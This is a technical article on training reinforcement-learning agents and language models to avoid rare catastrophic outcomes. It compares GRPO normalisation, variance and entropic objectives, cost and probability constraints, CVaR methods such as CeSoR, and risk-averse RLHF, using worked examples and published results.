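| No division | One disaster | 0.4% | +626 | −4,375 | +625 | −2,498 |

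The scores in a group add up to zero, so the total for the shortcut attempts tells us which way the update shifts the choice of route. For GRPO, the average over many groups is

0.996 × 4 + 0.004 × (−1.51) ≈ +3.98

which favours the shortcut, however many episodes the training includes. With groups split like this, the disaster would have to strike about one shortcut journey in four before training turned against the shortcut. In reality the shortcut stops being worthwhile at one in 5,001.

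The size of the loss has almost no effect on the score. A loss of 50 would score −2.64, and a loss of 5 million would score −2.65. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no score in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, which is about 2.65 for eight attempts. A wrong answer to a maths problem also scores −2.65 if it gets a reward of 0 and the other seven attempts get 1. Larger groups raise the limit, but a group would need more than 8,000 attempts for the shortcut's average score to have the correct sign.

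Li and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, in which a faulty reward is so extreme that it obscures the differences among the other attempts. Their method restores those differences, which in this example would mean restoring the clean shortcuts' lead over the slow route. But a formula based only on returns treats a scoring error and an equally extreme real disaster the same way.

The division also magnifies small gains. If the shortcut's reward were +0.001 instead of +1, it would still score +1 in every group without a disaster. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related effect in language-model agents, where small extra rewards for intermediate steps can dominate the scores when every attempt at the main task fails.

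Omitting the division by the standard deviation gives the right direction. The total for the shortcut is then half the sum of the four shortcut returns, so it averages 4 × (−4.001) / 2 ≈ −8. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed omitting it for a different reason, which is that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. They also removed a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty for long wrong answers.

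Their experiments used maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a test on a model with a billion parameters, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs without the two divisions, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. So removing them seems to do little harm to accuracy on maths problems. But every wrong answer in that training got the same reward, so the results can't show whether the change helps with rare disasters.

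Even without the division, training needs enough episodes. Only about one group in 250 contains a disaster, and every other group pushes the model towards the shortcut. By the time a disaster occurs, the model may take the shortcut so consistently that all eight attempts in the group use it. The scores still add up to zero, and because they all belong to the same route, the update leaves the choice of route unchanged. To avoid this, a developer can combine many groups in each update or ensure that some attempts always take the slow route.

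A score of −4,375 can also destabilise training, which is one reason to normalise scores. Many training programs instead limit the size of each update, which can cause the disaster to be underweighted again. Suppose the limit is 10 and each group produces its own update. In a typical run of 250 groups, 249 updates would each push towards the shortcut by 2, and the one from the group with a disaster would push back by only 10.

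### Language-model agents with rare destructive actions

Few published experiments use reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent in an environment where it occasionally does something destructive. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a similar method, training models with GRPO to use tools safely over several steps, but it examines how to reward safe behaviour rather than how learning changes as harm becomes rarer.

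*Gradient Coupling* (2025) proves that under GRPO, an action that adds a risk of failure has a negative expected score, so training should discourage it. The proof covers attempts that either succeed or fail, where the risky action has no benefit to offset the risk. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the shortcut does have a benefit, slightly more reward on almost every journey.

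There is more evidence on whether language models forget safety training, but it is mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites several studies in which further training eroded a chat model's safety, even when the new data were harmless. Plaut tested four models on tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. All four scored poorly on safety at first. They were then trained for safety, and kept 84% of the improvement after further training for helpfulness.

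Plaut suggests that the two kinds of training may overlap enough that the second largely preserves the effects of the first. The experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse transcripts. Risky actions therefore appeared in training as often as they did in the dataset, even if the models would rarely have taken them.

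## Choosing an objective that penalises bad outcomes more than the average does

Training normally maximises expected return, and this objective already favours the slow route over the shortcut if the agent meets the disaster often enough and the full loss reaches the learning rule. Developers choose a different objective when they want a disaster to count for more than its effect on the average. For example, if the loss from the disaster were only 500, an agent that maximised expected return would take the shortcut. A developer might still prefer the slow route, because a loss of 500 would bankrupt the company or because the estimate of p might be too low.

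In the formulas below, R is the return and E[…] is an expected value. When designers record harm separately from reward, C is the total harm, or cost, in an episode.

### Penalising variation

The oldest approach subtracts a penalty for unpredictable returns:

maximise E[R] − λ Var[R]

Var[R] is the variance of the return, its average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The shortcut's variance is about 25,000, nearly all of it due to the disaster. With λ = 0.001, the shortcut's value falls from −4 to −29. In the version with a loss of 500, the variance is about 251, so the slow route scores higher for any λ above 0.002.

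A variance penalty lowers a route's value for returns above the mean as well as below it. Suppose a third route returns 0 or +100 with equal probability. It never does worse than the slow route, but with λ = 0.03 its value is 50 − 75 = −25, so the agent takes the slow route. Replacing the variance with the semi-variance, which counts only returns below the mean, raises the value to +12.5. A return of 0 still counts as a shortfall because the mean is 50.

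Variance is also hard to train on. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, note that many objectives of this type are NP-hard, so no known efficient method finds the best policy in every case. Their algorithm instead finds a policy that small changes can't improve. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* and found that variance-based penalties made training unstable, because the updates depend on squared returns. Shrinking the rewards doesn't solve this, because dividing every reward by 100 divides the mean by 100 but the variance by 10,000, which can change which policy is best.

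The Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent returns, was one of the measures that trained more reliably. It grows in proportion to the size of a loss, while variance grows with the square, so it also puts less emphasis on the largest losses.

### The exponential objective

The exponential objective, also called the entropic objective, is

maximise −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

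The exponential converts each return into a number that grows quickly as the return gets worse. The formula averages these numbers, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of return. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the result as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff the agent would consider as good as the gamble. When β is close to zero, the certainty equivalent is close to the expected return, and a larger β makes the agent more cautious.

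| β | Value of the shortcut | Value if the disaster were one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −4.0 | +0.995 |
| 0.0001 | −5.5 | +0.994 |
| 0.001 | −137 | +0.85 |
| 0.01 | −4,309 | −3,618 |

At β = 0.001, the agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 137 to avoid one journey on the shortcut. At β = 0.01, it would accept a loss of 4,309, close to the 5,000 lost in the disaster itself. Once β is this large, the value is roughly −5,000 + log(1/p)/β, so it depends on p only through its logarithm. Making the disaster 1,000 times rarer improves the value by only 691, and the agent still refuses a route that is worth taking on average.

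For small β, the objective is approximately the mean minus a variance penalty, E[R] − (β/2) Var[R]. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives this expansion, rewritten here to match our sign convention. For the shortcut, the approximation works well at β = 0.0001, where it gives −5.25, but at β = 0.001 it gives about −16 when the true value is −137.

Unlike variance, the exponential objective lets an algorithm calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it, which is how most reinforcement learning algorithms work. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) traces the objective to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

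The main practical difficulty is that the exponential for the disaster is about 10⁴³ at β = 0.02, too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict these exponentials in Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, with four settings of β. Only one setting produced the best policy, but all four did when the network predicted the logarithm instead and they rescaled and clipped its updates. Because clipping can cap the effect of a large penalty, it is worth checking that a tenfold larger penalty still has a larger effect on training.

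Developers should also check the sign of β. In Granados and Pacheco's notation, a negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the objective in the opposite direction, to train a model towards unusually high rewards. Reversing the sign changes the shortcut's value at 0.01 from −4,309 to +0.90.

### Limits on expected cost

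A developer who records harm separately can put a limit, d, on its average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Training typically maximises E[R − λ(C − d)] and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it when the average cost is over the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human preferences, does this with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm.

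The limit applies only to the average, so it can permit a rare, enormous loss. Suppose the developer takes the disaster out of the reward and records it as a cost of 5,000. The shortcut's expected cost is then 5 per journey, so a limit of 6, set with scrapes and delays in mind, allows it. The agent will take the shortcut because the reward no longer includes the disaster. Plain expected return would have favoured the slow route, so the safety limit has made the outcome worse. The same limit would allow a loss of 5 million once in a million journeys.

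Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost guarantees nothing about rare, severe harms such as leaking private data.

A low enough limit on the average cost guarantees that large losses are rare. If the average is at most 0.05, the chance of losing 5,000 or more on a journey is at most 1 in 100,000. But that limit may also rule out policies whose only accidents are occasional scrapes.

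### Limits on the probability of a bad outcome

The alternative is to limit how often the cost exceeds some threshold ℓ:

maximise E[R] subject to P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

If ε is one in 10,000, this forbids the shortcut, however profitable it is on other days. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples from spacecraft control, intensive care, bankruptcy and power cuts. In these cases it is often easier to agree on an acceptable probability of disaster than on how large a penalty to give it. However, the size of the loss makes no difference once it passes the threshold. If ε is one in 100, the shortcut is allowed whether the disaster causes a loss of 5,000 or 5 million.

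If the cost is 1 for an episode with a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of disaster, so limiting one limits the other. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits generally differ. If a robot leans on an obstacle for 50 steps, a cost of 1 per step of contact adds up to 50, but a limit on the probability of collision counts one bad episode.

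Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compared two ways to keep the probability of a serious overload at or below 15% in a simulated power grid with a battery. Their method limited that probability directly and found the best allowed policy in all 60 trials, using 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The alternative limited expected cost, tightly enough to guarantee the same 15%, and could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples per combination. With more data it certified a policy, but the limit excluded the best one, which reduced the return by about 0.2%.

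Guarantees for small probabilities require many episodes. Mestres and colleagues' framework covers both types of limit, and they used it to train controllers that worked on a real humanoid robot and drone. But their worst-case formula requires at least 8.8 million episodes per policy update to keep the sampling error in a probability below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that the robot experiments did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

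### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Most of these objectives depend on more than the average return, so an agent that predicts only averages can't calculate them. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the network to predict the possible returns of each action and their probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos. Predicting this distribution doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the developer still has to choose a rule that turns the distribution into a single number.

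The network's output can also be too coarse to represent a rare disaster. Many networks predict a fixed number of quantiles, which are the returns that a given share of episodes fall at or below. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spaces K quantiles evenly at levels (k − ½)/K. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25%. The disaster on the shortcut accounts for only the lowest 0.1% of returns, so all 200 quantiles equal +1 even if the agent has unlimited data. The network would need at least 500 quantiles to represent the disaster.

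Even with enough quantiles, the extreme ones are hard to estimate from few examples. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to losses beyond a high threshold and extrapolates from it to worse ones. The paper reports better results than other risk-averse methods on several benchmarks. The approach suits tasks in which moderate losses give some indication of severe ones, as hard braking might for crashes. It would not help on the shortcut, because every journey before the first disaster returns exactly +1.

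Chittepu and colleagues apply the distributional idea to language models. They compare the harm scores of the model in training with those of a reference model, quantile by quantile, and require the model in training to have lower scores. The resulting models were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. However, the formula adds up the improvements and leaves out any quantile that gets worse. A large reduction in everyday harm could therefore satisfy the requirement while the rarest harms increased, unless the developer gives extra weight to the quantiles containing the rarest harms.

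### Replacing a rare event with a mean and a spread

A direct limit on a rare event wastes most of the data. Training scores an episode 1 if its cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and only the episodes that score 1 help to estimate the probability or show how to reduce it. If the event has probability p, a batch of N episodes contains about pN of them. At 2%, that is 20 in a batch of 1,000, and at 0.1% it is one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting these events by using Cantelli's inequality, which bounds their probability using only the mean cost μ and its standard deviation σ:

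P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), when μ is below ℓ

To keep the probability at or below ε, it is enough to keep the right-hand side there, which simplifies to

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For ε = 2%, this means the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. Every episode with any cost helps estimate μ and σ, so the agent can learn from ordinary costs before any episode's cost exceeds the threshold.

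Tangri and Calliess tested the method, which they call Canary, on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit and 30 training runs each. A four-legged robot had to run without using too much battery, another robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake without stepping on too many icy tiles. They compared Canary with training under no limit, training under a direct limit, and two methods that limit CVaR, the average over the worst episodes. Each cell gives the share of episodes over the cost threshold in the second half of training, then the average return.

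| Method | Battery | Hazards | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| Direct limit (CPO) | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| CVaR limit (CPPO) | 4.8%; 48 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 1.00 |
| CVaR limit (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary was the only method to average below 2% on all three tasks, although 13% of its runs on the hazard and lake tasks exceeded the limit. It also gave up a lot of return. On the battery task it exceeded the threshold a tenth as often as the limit allowed, which suggests that a less cautious method could have earned more.

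Cantelli's inequality is necessarily somewhat cautious because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Assuming a bell curve would be less cautious but dangerous. Tangri and Calliess calculated that it would have understated the risk by a factor of about 2 million on the battery task and 30,000 on the hazard task.

Canary's advantage depends on costs being common, as they are for the battery robot, which incurs one whenever it moves. On the shortcut, only a disaster incurs a cost, so Canary would have exactly as few useful episodes as a direct limit.

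### Choosing between them

If the developer can express the loss from a disaster on the same scale as reward, they can include it in the return and use expected return, a variance penalty or the exponential objective. The hypothetical car company that equates one accident with 100 million faultless miles could do this. If nobody can agree on an exchange rate, as with deaths in intensive care, a limit on the probability of the disaster is easier to defend.

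To check whether an objective also penalises everyday variation, the developer can remove the disasters from a set of recorded returns and recalculate the penalty. For the shortcut, the variance falls from 25,000 to zero, so the disaster accounts for the whole penalty. If the variance had barely fallen, the agent would mostly be learning to avoid everyday variation, and a limit with a high threshold would suit the task better.

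It helps to measure how much ordinary performance an objective gives up for each disaster avoided. When the disaster loses 500 and happens once in 1,000 journeys, an agent that always takes the slow route forgoes 999 in everyday gains for each disaster it avoids, about twice the loss. A cautious company might accept that. With the one-in-a-million disaster and β = 0.01, the agent forgoes about a million to avoid a loss of 5,000.

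These objectives only reweight outcomes the agent has sampled. After 500 journeys on the shortcut without a disaster, the exponential objective is +1 for every β, and the variance, the average cost and the measured probability of disaster are all zero, so the shortcut passes every test in this section.

With a limit on the probability of disaster, a developer can at least tell when there are too few data, by comparing the limit with an upper bound on that probability instead of the measured rate. One of Lu and Yi's algorithms does this. It runs the finished policy on fresh episodes, accepts it only if the upper bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports the question as unresolved. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 30,000 journeys without a disaster to meet a limit of one in 10,000.

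## Training on the worst outcomes with CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. The developer chooses that fraction, called the risk level α. At α = 5%, an agent gets credit only for improving the worst one in 20 of its episodes. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the expected return.

On the shortcut, the worst 5% of journeys consists of the 0.1% that end in disaster and another 4.9% that return +1. The CVaR is therefore

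(0.001 × (−5,000) + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ −99

The slow route always returns 0, so its CVaR is 0 and the agent should take it.

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below q, the return that separates the worst α of episodes from the rest. That definition works only if returns don't tie. On the shortcut q is +1, every return is at or below +1, and the definition gives the plain average of −4. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, also give a formula that handles ties:

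CVaR = the maximum over y of { y − E[max(y − R, 0)] / α }

The best y is q. With y = 1, the shortcut's average shortfall is 0.001 × 5,001 = 5.001, and 1 − 5.001/0.05 is again about −99.

| Risk level α | CVaR of the shortcut | CVaR if the disaster were one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −4 | +0.995 |
| 5% | −99 | +0.90 |
| 1% | −499 | +0.50 |
| 0.1% | −5,000 | −4 |

### Protection against wrong probabilities

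The bottom-right entry of the table is −4 because a disaster with probability one in a million has the same effect on CVaR at α = 0.1% as a disaster 1,000 times more likely has on the expected return. In general, CVaR is the lowest expected return an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the shortcut's disaster rate from 0.1% to 2%, so the CVaR is 0.02 × (−5,000) + 0.98 × 1, or about −99.

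This gives a developer one way to choose α. If the disaster's true rate might be ten times the simulator's, a risk level of 10% allows for that. But it doesn't protect against a disaster that the simulator leaves out, because multiplying a simulated rate of zero still gives zero.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to episodes with many steps. The adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but it has one budget for the whole episode. If the budget is 20 and it multiplies a probability by 4 at the first step, it has a factor of 5 left for the remaining steps. In an example from *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), α is 10% and the adversary uses its whole budget in one step, raising the chance of a bad event from 10% to 100%.

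Once an episode avoids the bad turn, it can no longer be among the worst 10%, so what the agent does next doesn't affect CVaR. Chow and colleagues' method plans for the worst possible outcome from then on. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* instead maximises expected return in such episodes, without worsening CVaR.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) takes the worst CVaR over a set of possible probabilities, which suits a developer who doubts the simulator's probabilities and also wants a cautious agent. For example, if the shortcut's disaster rate could be anything up to one in 200, the worst CVaR at 5% would be about −499.

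### Whole episodes and single steps

A developer can apply CVaR once to the return of the whole episode or at every step to the value of what follows, and the two approaches can differ greatly. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) call the first static risk and the second nested risk.

Suppose a journey has ten legs, and each leg has a 5% chance of a reward of −10 and otherwise gives 0. The worst 5% of journeys mostly have two bad legs, and their average return, the CVaR, is about −22.5. If the agent instead applies CVaR at every leg, it values each leg at −10 and the journey at −100. It is then preparing for a journey on which all ten legs go wrong, which happens about once in 10 trillion journeys. This is because applying CVaR at every leg gives the adversary a new budget of 20 each time, instead of one budget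 for the whole journey.

The step-by-step version is easier to train because, like the exponential objective, it lets the agent calculate values one step at a time. The whole-episode version is closer to what people usually mean by risk, but the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Chow and colleagues tried to solve this problem by dividing the whole-episode objective into steps, but Muni and colleagues cite two later papers showing that this division doesn't always lead to the best policy. The methods below all apply CVaR to whole episodes.

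### Estimating the gradient

To train a policy on CVaR, the developer needs its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that CVaR rises fastest. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived an estimate that needs only a batch of episodes:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Let q be the return of the episode at position αN, counting from the worst.
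3. For each episode at or below q, calculate R − q, which is zero or negative.
4. Multiply R − q by the direction that would make that episode's actions more likely.
5. Add up the results and divide by αN.

Because R − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities have to sum to one.

Ordinary policy-gradient training can subtract any constant baseline from each return, but CVaR training must subtract exactly q, because changing the policy also changes which episodes count as the worst. Tamar and colleagues showed that running ordinary training on the worst episodes without subtracting q can give an arbitrarily large error. Their estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the batch grows.

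For a batch of 400 journeys on the shortcut and a risk level of 5%, the estimated CVaR is the average of the worst 20 returns. There is a 67% chance that none of the 400 journeys ends in disaster. In that case q is +1, the estimated CVaR is +1, and R − q is zero for every episode, so the policy doesn't change. There is a 27% chance of exactly one disaster, which gives an estimate of (−5,000 + 19)/20 ≈ −249. The estimates average −99 over many batches, but no single batch gives that value.

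A batch without a disaster can make the policy worse. If ten of the 400 journeys took the slow route, those ten have the lowest returns, so the update makes the slow route less likely.

Lowering α doesn't help, because the number of disasters in a batch depends only on N and p. With α at 1%, the batch still has a 67% chance of containing no disaster, and CVaR uses only the four worst episodes. The developer would need about 3,000 shortcut journeys per batch for a 95% chance of at least one disaster.

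### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this method. It wastes data, since typical risk levels of 1% to 5% mean discarding 95% to 99% of every batch. It also discards the best episodes, so the agent may find a safe strategy and never learn from it, a problem they call "blindness to success".

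They demonstrated it in the Guarded Maze, where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at 5%.

Standard CVaR training never learned the long path. At times the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent wandered about in all of the worst episodes and met neither the guard nor the target. Each of these episodes returned −32, so q was −32, R − q was zero, and the policy stopped changing.

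Greenberg and colleagues proved that this trap is very hard to escape. Suppose a share β of a policy's episodes tie for the lowest return, and β is larger than α. The chance of getting out within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance is below one in 10 million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower it further. Starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way doesn't help either, because that policy prefers the short path.

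The same thing can happen with disasters if α is too small. Suppose 1% of journeys end in a loss of 5,000 and α is 0.1%. The worst 0.1% of episodes all return −5,000, so halving the disaster rate doesn't improve CVaR. α therefore needs to be larger than the agent's current disaster rate, at least early in training.

### A gradual risk level and riskier conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first lowers the risk level α gradually. Training begins at α = 100%, so the policy learns from every episode. The level then falls linearly, reaches its target after 80% of training, and stays there.

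The second part makes dangerous conditions more common. The developer chooses which settings of the environment the algorithm can adjust, such as the guard's frequency and average fee. The agent never observes these settings. After each batch, the algorithm finds the episodes with the lowest returns and moves the settings towards their conditions. It also weights each episode to correct for the altered frequencies. A fifth of the episodes keep the original settings, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent learns.

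The researchers limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. If the algorithm samples a condition 20 times too often, its weight should be 1/20 but stays at 1/5, so the condition counts four times as much as it should, which makes the agent more cautious.

Solving the maze required both parts. With riskier conditions alone, the agent still failed to learn from the long path. With the gradual risk level alone, it learned from journeys on the long path but still preferred the short one, because most of its training was at a high α. With both, the agent could learn from its good episodes while still meeting enough guards to learn how bad the short path's worst outcomes are.

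In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car made 20 random choices per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop, so about 4% of episodes contained one. At a risk level of 1%, standard CVaR training learned from only the worst four of 400 episodes, and it did worse than ordinary training even when judged by CVaR. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the other methods'. Its agent kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinarily trained agent had.

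In a third task, agents rented servers to handle user requests that occasionally surged. CeSoR's agent normally kept five servers and added more during a surge, while the standard CVaR agent paid for eight all the time.

CeSoR depends on which settings the developer makes adjustable. It can make emergency stops more common because their probability is one of those settings, but it can't add a hazard that none of them control.

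### Learning from the discarded episodes

Several newer methods use the whole batch without controlling the environment. One of them, return capping (2025), lowers every return above a cap to the cap and then trains as usual. The ideal cap is the q of the best policy. Here the best policy is the slow route, whose q is 0, so a clean journey on the shortcut counts as 0 instead of +1. A batch without a disaster then gives the agent no reason to prefer the shortcut, while a single disaster still counts in full. However, the developer rarely knows the best policy's q in advance.

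CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, and an agent can learn quantiles one step at a time from every episode, including the good ones. Luo and Delage therefore add a quantile gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. Both gradients optimize the same quantity, so the objective doesn't change.

They tested it with batches of only 20 episodes. In a maze with α = 10%, standard CVaR training failed because the worst returns were all equal. Return capping earned high returns but didn't settle on the safe path in every run. The new method quickly settled on the safe path in every run. In a moon-landing game where touching down on the right brought a random bonus or penalty, the new method was the only one whose agent learned to land on the left almost every time.

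These results are better evidence about learning speed than about rare disasters. In all three of Luo and Delage's tasks, the risky region gave a random reward on each visit, so the agent could discover the danger within a few episodes. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of the comparison because it requires control over the environment's randomness. They also haven't proved that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from any starting point, though a developer can phase out these updates and finish with ordinary CVaR training.

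One established approach to whole-episode CVaR sets a threshold and penalizes the agent for any shortfall below it, but only when the episode ends. Muni and colleagues instead penalize the agent at the step where the shortfall grows. Suppose the threshold is −10, each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and driving into a crater gives −10. An agent that hits a crater after six ordinary steps has a total of −16, so it receives a penalty of 6 at that moment and can connect it to the crater. For this to work, the agent has to keep track of its running total.

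In a small grid world, one training run produced policies for every risk level α. As α fell, the agent entered fewer craters, and it switched to a longer, safer route at an α between 50% and 60%. The method stores its values in a table, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works with neural networks. Its error bound grows in proportion to 1/α, so the bound is 100 times larger at 1% than at 100%.

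### Extrapolating the tail

At very small risk levels, even a large batch contains few of the episodes that count. Extreme value theory, the approach that Somavaji NS and colleagues used, makes up for this by drawing on less extreme losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks this way in a paper from October 2026. Their method picks a threshold loss u, usually one that between 1% and 20% of episodes exceed. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts above u, and calculates CVaR from the fitted curve:

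CVaR of the loss ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the excess losses, ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out, and s is the share of losses above u divided by α. If the curve fits badly at every candidate threshold, the method goes back to averaging the worst episodes.

The answer depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 5% of losses exceed 100, σ is 20, and α is 0.1%. With ξ = 0.2 the formula gives about 270, and with ξ = 0.4 it gives about 450. The data near the threshold may not distinguish the two values well.

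Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging. An agent traded a stock daily for 63 days to offset what it would owe on an option if the stock's price rose above 140. The price started at 100 and occasionally jumped, typically by about half. They trained one policy on the average of its worst 0.1% of losses and another on the fitted curve. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, drawn from the 0.1% of paths on which the option paid out most.

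| Hedging loss | Trained on the worst 0.1% | Trained on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, exceeded by 5% | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, exceeded by 5% | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The mean loss fell by 43% on extreme paths and barely changed under ordinary conditions. Extreme paths are so rare that this improvement changed the overall mean loss by less than 0.01. The advantage remained when the researchers varied the training data from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

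They warn against reading this as an equal reduction in overall risk, because the second test includes only extreme paths. In a comparison of four training runs per method, the fitted curve reduced CVaR faster at first, but the two methods had similar CVaR after about 20 passes through the data. The extreme test selected paths by the size of the option's payout, and those aren't necessarily the paths on which a given policy loses most. So the method clearly helped with large price rises, but it may not have improved CVaR, which it was designed to do.

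The method also assumes that unseen losses follow the same pattern as the seen ones. That was reasonable here, because about one path in 40 contained a jump and even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 jumps, so the agent only had to extrapolate to larger ones. But Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that the true tail may not follow the fitted curve even when a statistical test doesn't reject it.

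### Fine-tuning language models on the worst responses

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response, and training raises the average score. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained on the lowest-scoring responses instead. As in CeSoR, they changed the risk level gradually, starting with the full batch and then dropping more and more of the best responses. They did not use CeSoR's search for riskier conditions.

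The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with existing classifiers as reward models. In one task, the model had to finish a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF, and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The method also reduced toxicity on two other sets of prompts. Over three runs, the standard deviations for the two trained models were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

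Chaudhary and colleagues' update applies standard training to the lowest-scoring responses but omits the subtraction of q, which Tamar and colleagues had shown to be necessary. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the formula that maximises over y and uses a second network to predict the best y for each prompt. In most of its comparisons at a fixed risk level, this worked better than keeping only the lowest scores.

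Liu and colleagues mainly wanted a model whose caution a user can adjust after training. The model receives α along with the prompt, and a small set of extra parameters adjusts its behaviour to match. These parameters added about 1% to the model's size and 8% to its training time. They trained the model at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. The table gives a harm classifier's average safety scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, for a model with 70 million parameters. Higher scores are safer.

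| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| No fine-tuning, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

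The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. The results were broadly similar when a larger language model acted as judge, which preferred the separately trained models in 49% to 56% of comparisons across three tasks. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

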